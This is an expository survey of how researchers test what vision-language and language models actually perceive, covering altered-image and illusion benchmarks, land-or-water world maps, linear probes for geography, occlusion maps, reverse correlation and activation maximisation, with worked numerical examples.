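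Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the altered ones. Two open models, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%), did better on the altered pictures than both Claude Sonnet 5 and the other commercial model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

The rise from 2% to about 50% does not measure progress between 2025 and 2026, because guessing gives 25% on a four-option question and a giraffe with five heads is harder to overlook than a puma with five legs. Within the 2026 test, accuracy ranged from 20% for bugs to 82% for buildings. The models gave the usual count in about two-thirds of cases when the editor had removed something, compared with 22 to 36% when it had added something.

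People scored 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones. These figures slightly overstate people's accuracy, because each is based on the majority vote of 25 participants who had passed a qualifying trial in which six of the ten pictures were altered. The participants therefore knew to expect unusual counts, while the models had no such preparation. A test with a warning showed that this difference explains little of the 48-point gap between people and the models.

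### Why 50% can mean no sensitivity at all

Optical illusions are a second kind of familiar picture. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two circles of the same size look unequal to people because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. Many vision-language models correctly answer that the two are equal, but this does not establish that they are immune to the illusion. Books and websites that print the figure also explain it, so a model can give the right answer without comparing the circles.

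To find out, the researcher draws an altered version in which the central circles really do differ in size. Take a balanced set of 50 original and 50 altered figures, and a model that answers "equal" to all of them. It gets all the originals right and all the altered figures wrong, so its accuracy is 50%. Its sensitivity is the difference between how often it answers "equal" to each kind:

sensitivity = share of "equal" on originals − share of "equal" on altered figures = 1 − 1 = 0

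The model gave the same answer after the sizes of the circles changed, so its answer cannot have depended on the sizes. In this sense, the model has shown recall rather than perception. It might still be able to detect the difference if asked another question, but these answers are not evidence that it can.

A second model answers "equal" to 40 of the 50 originals and 15 of the 50 altered figures. Its accuracy is (40 + 35)/100, or 75%, and its sensitivity is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. On a balanced set with two possible answers, sensitivity is always twice the accuracy minus one, so an accuracy of 50% always means a sensitivity of zero. Finding the cause requires separate accuracy scores for the originals and the altered figures. A model that always answers "equal" scores 100% on the originals and 0% on the altered figures, while one that guesses at random scores about 50% on both. In the illusion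 task of VLMBias, the five models averaged 78% on the originals and 24% on the altered figures, which is close to the result of always giving the same answer.

### Removing the part that causes the illusion

A model may also keep answering "equal" because it cannot detect small differences in size. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, built a test called VI-Probe that can distinguish between these causes. They took 27 classic illusions and generated original figures, each with altered versions at ten strengths. They also made a control for every figure by removing the inducers, the parts that cause the illusion, such as the surrounding circles in the Ebbinghaus illusion.

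The group asked two opposite questions about each figure, whether the two targets are the same and whether they are different, and counted a model as correct only if it answered both correctly. Guessing therefore gives 25%. They tested 15 models from 2025. Five are listed below with their percentage accuracy.

| | Illusion, original | Illusion, altered | Control, original | Control, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
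| GPT-5 | 92 | 4 | 97 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76 | 21 | 92 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68 | 28 | 89 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46 | 51 | 84 | 62 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 78 | 16 | 89 | 24 |

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both average 48% on the illusions, but only GPT-5 gives almost the same answer every time. In the controls, which removed the inducers, GPT-5 detected about half of the differences that it almost never reported with the inducers present. A human-like illusion cannot explain this, because it would have made GPT-5 call the original circles unequal, and GPT-5 got 92% of the originals right. The results fit better with the explanation that GPT-5 recognized the famous figure.

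Qwen3-VL-32B is a different case. It missed most of the differences even in the plain controls, where there was no famous figure to recognise. Its errors on the altered illusions are therefore poor evidence of recall. Sun and colleagues express the comparison as a ratio:

*R* = (drop in accuracy from original to altered illusions) / (drop from original to altered controls)

Alteration lowered GPT-5's scores about twice as much when the inducers were present as when they were absent (87.3/44.3, or 1.97). For Qwen3-VL-32B, the ratio is 0.96. Some alterations were too small for people to notice reliably, so the low scores on altered figures are partly due to hard items in both conditions.

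Sun and colleagues also tested the size illusions with an instruction to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. GPT-5 gained 64 points on the altered figures but lost 84 on the originals, so its average score fell. Sun and colleagues take the gain to mean that GPT-5 can see the difference once the instruction suppresses memory, but a model that had merely switched its default answer from "same" to "different" would produce the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 21 points on the altered figures and lost 18 on the originals, so its average barely improved.

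### "Is longer" and "looks longer"

The wording of the question matters more for illusions than for legs, because an illusion has two familiar answers. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two equal lines end in fins pointing opposite ways, which makes one line look longer. Textbooks cover both the equal lengths and the apparent difference, so the answer a model should recall depends on whether the researcher asks how long the lines are or how long they look.

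For *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) made 300 new drawings of 25 illusions and asked about each in eight ways, from a neutral "Which line looks longer?" to a version that first states the true answer. In October 2026, he collected 460,800 answers from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, with reasoning on and off, each in a fresh conversation.

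When the question was which line is *actually* longer, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. Haiku gave it 3% of the time with reasoning and 13% without. When the question was which line *looks* longer, 71 to 89% of answers were the illusory one, even after the prompt had stated that the lines were the same length.

To check whether these answers depended on the picture, Watanabe also drew each illusion with its inducers reversed, so that the other line should look longer. He then calculated what share of the answers that named a side matched the illusion's predicted side. A model that always answers "top" scores 0.5, because "top" is the predicted side in half of the pictures. Sonnet with reasoning scored 0.85 after the prompt had told it the truth. It scored 1.00 on the Müller-Lyer figure but was at chance on the Ponzo figure, in which converging lines make one of two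 equal bars look longer.

A model could follow the reversal without having a human-like illusion. It could have learned that people see lines with outward fins as longer, recognise which line has them, and answer accordingly. Watanabe acknowledges that his data cannot distinguish this from a human-like illusion.

For some figures the evidence of recall is much clearer. In the Kanizsa triangle, three discs have wedges cut out that face inward, so people see a triangle that isn't drawn. Watanabe's control turns the wedges outward, which removes the triangle, but the models still reported one in 90 to 100% of answers. The psychologist Tomer Ullman had described this kind of error in *The illusion-illusion* (2024), which found that vision-language models of that time reported illusions in pictures without the structure that causes them.

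The low rate of illusory answers to "actually longer" could also reflect recall. Watanabe included real differences of 10% only in controls without inducers, where Sonnet detected them almost every time. In the full illusion figures the lines were always equal, so a model that had memorised "they are the same" would answer correctly every time. Showing these newer models unequal lines with the fins in place, as in VI-Probe, would test whether they rely on recall.

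Changing the wording of the prompt has so far had little effect on counting. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "this parrot" with "this animal" in the question and found almost no change, so the name of the subject does not seem to trigger the usual answer. When they added a warning that some images were digitally altered and the instruction "Count only what you actually see," average accuracy rose from 49.5% to 53.8%. If the models had answered "two legs" because they interpreted the question as being about parrots in general, or treated the extra legs as a flaw in the picture, this addition should have helped much more.

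### Could the models simply not see the detail?

A model can have a high bias rate either because it detects the fifth leg and ignores it or because it can't detect the leg clearly. In the second case, "four" is the best guess available, so the errors will still cluster on the usual count. Alzahrani and colleagues argue that a simple inability to count would scatter the errors, but that holds only if the model has no reason to favor one number over another.

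Size plays some part, since the models in VLMBias were right on 18% of the altered shoe logos but only 0.4% of the altered car logos, which take up much less of the picture. But when Vo and colleagues presented every picture at three sizes, from 384 to 1,152 pixels on the longer side, accuracy hardly changed. They also trained a linear probe on the output of image encoders of the kind these models use, and it got leg counts right 95% of the time. The encoders therefore preserved the information needed to count legs, though the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the language model could use it.

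Cutting the subject out of its background raised accuracy from 17% to 38% and lowered the bias rate from 76% to 35%. Removing the background adds no detail to the legs or stripes, so poor resolution cannot have been the whole problem. The comparison is cleanest for the photographs, because the researchers sometimes changed flags, boards and other computer-drawn figures so much that they no longer resembled the originals.

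Alzahrani and colleagues tried a similar manipulation on newer models. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted made the subject harder to recognise and raised accuracy by 4.3 points. In 14 open models, they also increased the attention weights for the relevant patches of the picture, so that those patches contributed more to the later steps of the computation. This raised accuracy by 3.3 points on average, even though they picked the best of 12 settings for each model. Letting four open models reason before answering added 3.8 points. Accuracy rose in each case, as the recall explanation predicts, but each gain closed less than a tenth of the gap between the models and people, and most of that gap remains unexplained.

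### When the usual answer is a good guess

Relying on what is usually true can be the right policy. Suppose one dog photograph in 10,000 shows a real fifth leg, and a model's image encoder signals a fifth leg in 95% of those photographs and in 1% of ordinary ones, perhaps because of a tail. Among a million photographs, the encoder signals 95 of the 100 that have a fifth leg and gives 9,999 false signals. Fewer than 1% of the signals are correct, so a model that answers "four" in spite of the signal will nearly always be right.

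If one in ten pictures is altered, however, the same encoder gives 95,000 correct signals and 9,000 false ones, so the model should rely on them. A warning that some images are altered ought to have the same effect. Since the actual warning raised accuracy by only 4.3 points, either the models' internal evidence is much weaker than in this example, or the models hardly adjust to the information in the prompt.

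*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested a reliance of this kind that involves no particular animal or logo. Models judged statements about computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones on a flat floor as true or false. One statement concerned whether a pink cube would fit between two other objects. The cube is 132 pixels wide in the picture and the gap only 60, but the cube is much nearer to the camera. On the floor, the gap measures 1.85 units and the cube 1.12, so the cube fits. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that it does not.

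For each of five relations, such as "taller" and "touching", Dan chose a cue that can be read from the flat picture. For "fits", the cue is a comparison of widths in pixels. He selected the scenes so that the cue is right for exactly half of the statements, so a model using only the cue scores 50%, as with the illusions. The shortcut gap is the accuracy where the cue is right minus the accuracy where it is wrong. On scenes of medium difficulty, GPT-5.5 scored 96% where the cue was right and 61% where it was wrong, a gap of 35 points. The gap was 21 points for Opus 5.5 and 25 for Gemini. All three models ran with little reasoning.

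Some of the gap has other causes. For "touching", every statement with a misleading cue involves one object partly hiding another, and for "between", many of the statements with a misleading cue are borderline cases. Without these two relations, the gaps range from 7 to 29 points across the three levels of difficulty. The largest gaps were for "fits", and they remained after Dan adjusted for how close each item was to the borderline, how much of the objects was hidden and several other features of the scenes.

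In scenes with randomly placed objects, the cues for four of the relations were right 82 to 99% of the time. Using them would therefore usually help a model trained on ordinary photographs. Dan makes this point and adds that people also correct only partly for distance when they judge real scenes.

But relying on a cue that is usually right is reasonable only if the picture offers nothing better, and these pictures contain better evidence. Dan wrote a simple program that takes the widths in pixels and scales them by how far each object stands below the horizon. It ignores that a gap looks narrower at an angle, so it fails badly on some scenes. But when an object looked narrow enough for the gap only because it was farther away, the program was right 93% of the time at medium difficulty, compared with 83% for Opus 5.5, 47% for GPT-5.5 and 43% for Gemini. More reasoning raised GPT-5.5's accuracy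 from 33% to 57% across all the "fits" items with a misleading cue. When Dan replaced the picture with the objects' floor coordinates and an exact definition of each relation, all three models answered at least 99% of the statements correctly. This shows that they could apply the relations and that most of their errors came from working out the layout from the picture.

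## Many single questions combined into one picture

The tests described so far reduce many answers to a score, such as accuracy or shape bias. When the stimuli have a natural arrangement, such as locations on Earth, a researcher can instead plot each answer at the position of its stimulus to make a picture. Each answer carries little information, but an error covering half an ocean, which would disappear in an average, is obvious on a map.

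Researchers have built single pictures from many separate questions by asking a language model about points on the globe, covering a photograph one small piece at a time, and averaging images of random noise.

### Land or water?

In August 2025 a blogger who writes as henry published *How Does A Blind Model See The Earth?*, a collection of world maps extracted from language models. The method starts with a grid of latitudes and longitudes, usually one point every 2 degrees. For each point, the model receives the coordinates in a fresh context, with an instruction to answer only "Land" or "Water". The software reads the probability of each word as the next token and colours the point by the share that belongs to land:

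share for land = P(land) / (P(land) + P(water))

If "Land" has a probability of 0.30 and "Water" 0.10, the share is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. The remaining 0.60 belongs to other tokens, such as a "The" that would begin a full sentence. The division discards this information, so probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001 also give 0.75, although the model would almost never give either answer.

A 2-degree grid has 180 × 90 = 16,200 points. Halving the spacing to 1 degree doubles the number of points in both directions, so it takes four times as many questions, or 64,800. The points are spread unevenly over the Earth because lines of longitude converge towards the poles. A third of the points lie more than 60 degrees from the equator, in zones that make up only 13% of the surface.

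Anthropic's service did not provide token probabilities, and few of Google's models did. For most of these models, henry asked each question four times at temperature 1 and counted the answers. Four answers allow only five values: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The standard error, the typical size of the random error, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.5 × 0.5/4) = 0.25

at a point where the true share *p* is one half. One such point in eight will come out as pure land or pure water by chance. Halving the error takes 16 answers per point. Claude Opus was so expensive that its map rests on one answer per point, which leaves no shades at all. A speckled coast on the Claude and Gemini maps may therefore come from the sampling, and comparing them with the smoother maps of open models is risky.

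The maps improve most clearly with model size in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 series. The smallest model, with 500 million parameters (adjustable numbers), put land everywhere. A model three times as large put land mainly in the northeast and little in the southwest. The 7-billion-parameter model produced separate smooth blobs roughly where the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania should be, and a larger model's map had a recognisable Africa and South America. A version trained further for programming did much worse than the general model of the same size.

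Larger models did not always produce better maps. Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, did worse than the older Llama 3.1, with 70 billion. GPT-4.1 did so well that henry suspected its training had included artificial geographical data, while the small GPT-4.1 nano did badly. The map from Gemini 2.5 Flash has recognisable outlines of all the inhabited continents, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) counted it among the better results. Readers noticed specific errors: an enormous Australia in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen, a thin South America and patches of sea in Asia in Llama 3, and, in many models, a Madagascar joined to Africa.

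All these judgements were made by eye, because henry chose not to score the maps. A score would need a baseline, because water covers about 71% of the Earth and a model that always answered "Water" would be right on about 71% of evenly spread points.

The smallest Qwen model may have produced a map of solid land because it favours the first option in the instruction, which is "Land", or because it failed to follow the instruction. Either explanation is simpler than a belief in a world without oceans. In a more capable model, a weaker preference for "Land" would make every continent too large. Training that makes answers more confident would sharpen the coasts without changing the model's geographical knowledge. According to a reader, one chat version of an OpenAI model differed from its sibling in this way, and the effect was like turning up the contrast in an image editor.

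### What smooth blobs are evidence of

In the comments, henry argued that the smaller models' errors are evidence against the idea that they memorised individual points. Training text mentions the coordinates of cities far more often than those of empty land, so a model that had memorised places should produce spikes of land around population centres. The maps show large, smooth ellipses instead. From this, henry inferred that the models have some internal notion of geographical distance and treat continents as units.

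Other readers objected that the training text must have included large tables of coordinates and thousands of encyclopedia articles that list them. The reply was that the exact question, whether a given coordinate is land or water, is unlikely to appear there. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because nearly every town in such a table is on land, and a model could learn from that which coordinates are likely to be land without ever seeing the question.

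The model could then fill the gaps by interpolation. A commenter pointed out that if 15° N, 12° E and 15° N, 14° E are both land, 15° N, 13° E probably is too. A network with limited capacity that fits a boundary through such points would tend to produce smooth blobs, and the smoothness would come from the numbers rather than from a notion of distance on the Earth. A faint cross in one of the Qwen maps supports this suspicion. It runs along the points where latitude and longitude are the same number, a pattern that exists in the digits of the prompt but not in geography.

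A model that interpolates has still learned more than a list of points. It receives coordinates as strings of characters, and *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the tokens do not explicitly encode which places are close together. The strings "99" and "101" have little in common, so a model that treats them as neighbours has learned something about numerical order. The blobs rule out a bare lookup table, but they are consistent with both a crude map and a smooth rule about pairs of numbers.

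To help separate these possibilities, a commenter proposed asking the model whether you would be on land if you started in Paris and went a certain distance north and another distance east. This prompt contains no coordinates, so if the answers showed the same misplaced coastlines, the model would more likely be using one map for both questions.

The maps may also understate what a model has learned. A person who can draw the world from memory may not know what lies at 15° N, 12° E. *GeoLLM* (2023) found that language models of the time struggled to identify places from coordinates alone, so its prompts also included an address and a list of nearby places.

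Notation can distort a map too. In *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, Decoupes and Guille (2026) reversed the question and asked models for the coordinates of the 1,000 most populous French municipalities. The best model, Mistral-Small-24B, was off by 87 km on average. Some Mistral and Llama models could not produce the negative longitudes needed for places west of Greenwich, so they put the towns of Brittany east of the meridian, and the westernmost towns moved farthest. A missing minus sign is enough to cause this error, even though the resulting map looks like a gross misunderstanding of France.

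### Coordinates read from activations

A linear probe avoids the problem of phrasing, because the model does not have to answer anything. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fed the names of 39,585 places, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", into Llama-2 models and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. In each layer this gives a list of several thousand numbers per place. They then looked for weights that turn the list into a latitude and a longitude by multiplying and adding. The method, called ridge regression, chooses the weights *W* that minimise

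‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + *λ*‖*W*‖²

where each row of *A* holds the activations for one place and each row of *Y* its true coordinates. The first term is the total squared error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual places.

The group tested the probe on places it had not been fitted to and scored it with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average. For Llama-2-70b, *R*² was 0.91 for the world, 0.86 for the United States and 0.36 for New York City. A more flexible, nonlinear probe reached only 0.93 for the world, so simple weighted sums could recover nearly all the recoverable information.

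A high *R*² does not by itself show that the network contains a map. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the activations might only indicate which country a place is in, and the probe could then assign each country its own latitude and longitude. Suppose three towns in one country lie at latitudes 10, 12 and 14, and three in another at 50, 52 and 54. A probe that predicts 12 for the first three and 52 for the others has a total squared error of 16. Always predicting the overall average, 32, gives 2,416. *R*² is 1 − 16/2,416, or about 0.99, although the probe cannot order any two towns in the same country.

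To test this explanation, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes with one country left out at a time. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. For Llama-2-70b, this error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the place's country was left out of the fitting data. Random predictions would give 0.5. The probes placed the missing countries in roughly the right direction but not at the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features, because regions smaller or larger than countries could play the same role.

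Word statistics are another rival explanation, because texts tend to mention neighbouring places together. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which language models such as GPT-2 predicted city coordinates no better than Word2Vec, a method that assigns each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words around it. The paper proposes using this kind of list as a control for published probing results. Where language models do better, it distinguishes sorting places into countries from ordering them within a country, since a map requires both.

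In *There is a globe in your LLM*, jacob_drori (2024) fitted a probe to landmarks' three-dimensional positions on a sphere instead of their latitude and longitude. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average error was 535 miles, measured in a straight line through the Earth. The test left out about 7,000 of 40,000 landmarks because the model had named the wrong country for them, so the error for all landmarks would probably be larger. The same activations also gave a good flat map, so a probe's success does not show whether the model uses a globe, a flat map or neither.

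That requires changing the activations and checking whether the answers change to match. Modell (2026) did this for dates in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*. He shifted Llama 2-7b's activations along a curve his probe had found, which changed the release years the model gave for songs, films and books. He also reports that many US states are separable in the activations, but he reports no matching intervention for places.

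Probes also work on photographs. In *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026) recovered the coordinates of landmarks from a Qwen2.5 model with an *R*² of up to 0.88 when the prompt asked where the picture was taken. Models trained on pictures alone mostly averaged below 0.3 across all kinds of images.

The land-or-water map has one advantage over all these probes. A probe is trained on the true coordinates, so part of the geography it shows may come from that training. Nothing in henry's procedure contains the outline of Africa, so when the outline appears, it must come from the model.

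### Covering a photograph piece by piece

Occlusion applies the same approach to one photograph and asks which parts of it matter to a classifier. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered part of a picture with a grey square, recorded the classifier's output, moved the square and repeated this across the whole picture. In the usual form of the method, each position on the map gets the value

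importance = score for the original picture − score with the patch in place

If the score for "dog" is 0.90 and falls to 0.25 when the patch covers the face, the face gets 0.65. If covering the grass only lowers the score to 0.88, the grass gets 0.02.

The number of questions depends on the step between positions. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) moved a patch 29 pixels wide in steps of 3 pixels over pictures 224 pixels wide. That gives (224 − 29)/3 + 1 = 66 positions in each direction, or 4,356 altered pictures for one map.

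Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their network recognised the object itself or relied on its surroundings, and they show three examples. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the channel with the strongest response in the last convolutional layer picked out the text on the car, but the class score depended most on the wheel. In the third picture, the strongest channel picked out people's faces, but the score for the correct class depended on a dog. The strongest channel therefore does not always respond to the part of the picture that most affects the label. Three pictures are too few to show that the network generally relies on objects rather than background.

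A classifier may rely on an area that an occlusion map leaves blank. The wolf classifier from the first section gave the wolf on snow 0.96. When a small patch covers some of the snow, plenty remains visible, and the score might fall only to 0.95. The map could be almost blank even though the score depends almost entirely on snow. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that this happens because occlusion measures only what one patch adds when everything else is present. Replacing the whole background avoids the problem, but the researcher must already suspect the background.

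Some areas have negative importance, because covering them raises the score. *Grad-CAM* (2016) found such areas on maps for the class "tiger cat" and suggested that they may contain evidence for other classes. With softmax probabilities, covering a dog in the same picture can raise the probability of "tiger cat" even if the cat's score before softmax does not change, because the probability that "dog" loses has to go to other classes. Mapping the scores before softmax removes this effect.

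The size of the patch also changes the map. *SAM* (2020) placed a tennis ball 19 pixels wide on a black background and found that the area marked as important grew with the patch, until it was larger than the ball. A patch that is too small may barely change the score. *Grad-CAM* compared patch widths from 10 to 90 pixels and chose 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. Because the outline of an area on an occlusion map depends partly on the patch, a researcher should check that a conclusion holds at several patch sizes.

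Grey squares are also rare in ordinary photographs, so the score may fall because the picture looks unusual rather than because the square covers something important. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) deals with this by giving less weight to altered pictures that look unlike the training data. The square can also look like evidence for a class. In pictures of handwritten digits, it may pass for a 0 or for part of an 8 or 9, according to *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022). The 2019 work on generative models instead filled the hole with plausible scenery. This makes the picture more natural, but the result also depends on what the generator puts there.

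### Averaging random noise

Reverse correlation needs no photograph to start from. The researcher shows many images of random noise, sometimes with a faint figure added, and asks a yes/no question about each. By chance, some noise images are slightly brighter in places where the observer looks for brightness, and these get "yes" more often. Subtracting the average noise on "no" trials from the average on "yes" trials therefore brings out the pattern that influenced the answers. The result is called a classification image:

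classification image = average noise on "yes" trials − average noise on "no" trials

Psychologists have used the method on people since the 1990s, and neuroscientists use a close relative of it on single neurons.

Suppose that an image has four pixels, each either bright (+1) or dark (−1). A network answers "yes" when top left + top right − bottom left is greater than zero, and it ignores the bottom right pixel. There are 16 possible images, and the network answers "yes" to eight of them. If the researcher shows each image once, the averages are:

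| Pixel | Average on "yes" | Average on "no" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Top right | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Bottom left | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The differences recover the rule exactly and require only the network's answers. The method therefore works on closed systems, where researchers can't compute images from the network's gradients.

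Suppose the network answers "yes" whenever the two top pixels match, whether both are bright or both are dark. Each pixel is bright in half of the "yes" images and half of the "no" images, so every average is zero and the classification image is blank, even though the answer depends entirely on those two pixels. The method finds the separate effect of each pixel but misses effects that exist only in combination. Much of what a deep network computes may depend on such combinations.

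Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, tried the method on a small convolutional network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. They gave it a million noise images and averaged the images it assigned to each digit. People can easily recognise the digits 0 to 7 in the averages. The network classified most of the noise as 8. Borji and Lin thought this might be because an 8 shares so much of its structure with other digits. The network had to assign every image to a digit, so this does not mean that the noise closely resembles an 8.

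One test measured how much information the averages contained by using them as templates. Software compared each real test digit with all ten averages and chose the best match. This was right 25.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 63.1% for templates made by averaging real digits. The averages therefore capture part of what distinguishes the digits but very little of how a network reaches 99.2% accuracy.

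How recognisable a picture looks is also a poor guide to how much information it contains as a template. Borji and Lin repeated the test with logistic regression, a simple classifier that computes one weighted sum for each digit. Its averages did not look like digits to people, but they classified digits correctly 47.6% of the time when used as templates. Borji and Lin suggest that the readable pictures from the convolutional network may mean that it extracts features as human vision does. Their results with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, weaken that suggestion, because the averages from a convolutional network trained on those photographs did not resemble the classes, perhaps because the objects are less neatly aligned than digits.

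The number of trials becomes a serious limit for larger networks. Random variation in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of images, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many images. For the digits, shapes began to appear after about 10,000 noise images. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a million were too few: ResNet-152 never chose 564 of the classes, and the templates were right 0.18% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. These noise images were also only 32 pixels wide, while the network was trained on images 224 pixels wide.

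Borji and Lin reduced the number of trials by using noise with faint structure derived from the training pictures. For digits, this raised the accuracy of the templates from 25.8% to 35.5%. But if the noise contains faint strokes, an average that looks like a digit may get some of its shape from the noise. A useful control would be to shuffle the network's answers among the same noise images and average them again, because any digit that still appeared could not have come from the network.

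## Images optimised to excite one part of a network

Averaging noise takes many trials because it uses only the network's outputs. A researcher who also has the weights can directly compute an image that excites a chosen unit or class, a method called activation maximisation or feature visualisation. If the image for a unit is full of feathers, the unit seems to detect feathers. Several groups have tested whether such interpretations are reliable.

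### From noise to a picture

The search starts with a picture of random noise. The software runs the picture through the network, records the chosen unit's activation and computes the gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each pixel value would change the activation. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and high consists of 150,528 such values, and one backward pass through the network yields the gradient for all of them. The software then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats the process with the new picture. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses 1,000 of these steps. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the network's weights instead of the picture.

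If *a*(*x*) is the unit's activation for the picture *x*, each step is

*x* ← *x* + *η* ∂*a*(*x*)/∂*x*

where *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method. They used it on early networks that learned without labels, and *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) took it up for image classifiers.

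Left to itself, the search tends to produce meaningless noise. Most versions therefore maximise the activation minus a penalty:

*x*\* = arg max [*a*(*x*) − *λR*(*x*)]

Here *R*(*x*) measures something undesirable about the picture, such as roughness, and *λ* sets its weight. The step becomes *x* ← *x* + *η*(∂*a*/∂*x* − *λ* ∂*R*/∂*x*).

The researcher also has to decide what *a* is. It can be one neuron at one position, a channel averaged over the whole picture, the score of a class, or the difference between two models' scores, which produces images that the two models score differently. For a class, the score before softmax usually works better than the probability. The usual explanation, as for occlusion maps, is that the search can raise the probability of "wolf" just by lowering the score for "dog", without making the picture any more wolf-like. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev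 and Schubert, 2017) also reports that scores before softmax gave better pictures, but suggests that softmax may simply make the search harder.

### Two units worked out by hand

Suppose that each pixel value is a difference from mid-grey, so that positive numbers are brighter and negative numbers darker. A linear unit, whose output is simply the weighted sum of the pixels, has no maximum, because doubling the contrast of a picture that excites it doubles the activation. The problem has an answer only if the picture's length ‖*x*‖, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, is fixed. The activation is

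*w* · *x* = ‖*w*‖ ‖*x*‖ cos *θ*

where *θ* is the angle between the weights and the picture. The cosine is largest, at 1, when the two point the same way. The best picture of length *c* is therefore *x*\* = *c w*/‖*w*‖, which is the weight vector itself, rescaled. With weights of 3 and 4 and a length of 1, the best picture is (0.6, 0.8), which gives 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. Putting all the brightness into the second pixel gives only 4.

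A penalty on length leads to the same pattern. With *R*(*x*) = ‖*x*‖² and *λ* = 0.5, the gradient of the whole objective is *w* − *x*. Starting from (0.1, −0.2) with *η* = 0.1, the first two steps reach (0.39, 0.22) and about (0.65, 0.60). Each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance to (3, 4). So for a linear unit, the image shows all the unit's weights, apart from their overall scale.

The second case is the rule from the last section, where the network answered "yes" whenever two pixels matched and averaging the noise images revealed neither matching pattern. A unit that outputs *x*₁ × *x*₂ behaves similarly, since the product is positive when both pixels are bright or both are dark. Its gradient is (*x*₂, *x*₁), so each pixel moves towards the sign of the other. With *η* = 0.5, a search from (0.3, −0.1) goes to (0.25, 0.05) and then to (0.275, 0.175), and it ends with two bright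 pixels. A search from (0.1, −0.3) goes to (−0.05, −0.25) and ends with two dark ones. Each run of activation maximisation therefore finds one of the two patterns, but the result doesn't show that the other exists.

Repeating the search from different noise helps only if both patterns are easy to reach. If one start in 50 leads to the second pattern, 20 runs will miss it 67% of the time.

Olah and colleagues optimised several images together and added a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. For one unit in the network GoogLeNet, a single optimised image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. The varied images included some without eyes and one with upward curves, so the researchers revised their description to fur texture. Photographs that excited the unit fitted this description, including one of a spoon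 with a colour and texture like dog fur. For another unit, the varied images showed cats, foxes and cars. The added term can also mislead, because it sometimes introduces unrelated details, such as eyes.

### Keeping the search away from noise

Without a penalty, the search usually ends in a fine, high-contrast pattern that excites the unit strongly but in which a person can't recognise anything. Olah and colleagues say that the causes are not fully understood. One cause seems to be that many networks shrink their maps between layers by skipping positions or pooling neighbours, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. The patterns also resemble the tiny changes researchers make to images to cause classifiers to fail. To avoid these patterns, researchers use regularisers, which restrict the images that the search can reach.

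Some regularisers penalise roughness, such as total variation, which adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. For a row of pixels with values −1, 1, −1, 1 the total is 6, and for −1, −1, 1, 1 it is 2, although both rows contain the same values. The penalty therefore steers the search towards broad shapes. It also discourages real edges and fine fur, so a smooth picture does not mean that the unit ignores detail.

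The software can also move the picture by a few pixels in a random direction before each step, and it may rotate or resize it slightly. Stripes one pixel wide swap bright and dark when they move by one pixel, so a pattern that raises the activation in one position lowers it in the next, and over many steps the changes cancel. Such a shift leaves the outline of an eye almost intact. The recipe in Olah and colleagues' article runs for 2,560 steps, with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and changes in size of up to 5%. *SALVE* (2025) still combined random transformations with penalties on length and total variation, using them to picture features that a second network had extracted from a classifier's activations.

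Many versions also represent the picture as a sum of waves and adjust those instead of the pixels. Olah and colleagues rescaled the waves so that broad and fine ones counted equally, and got better pictures faster. They could not say whether this only speeds up the search or also changes which picture it produces.

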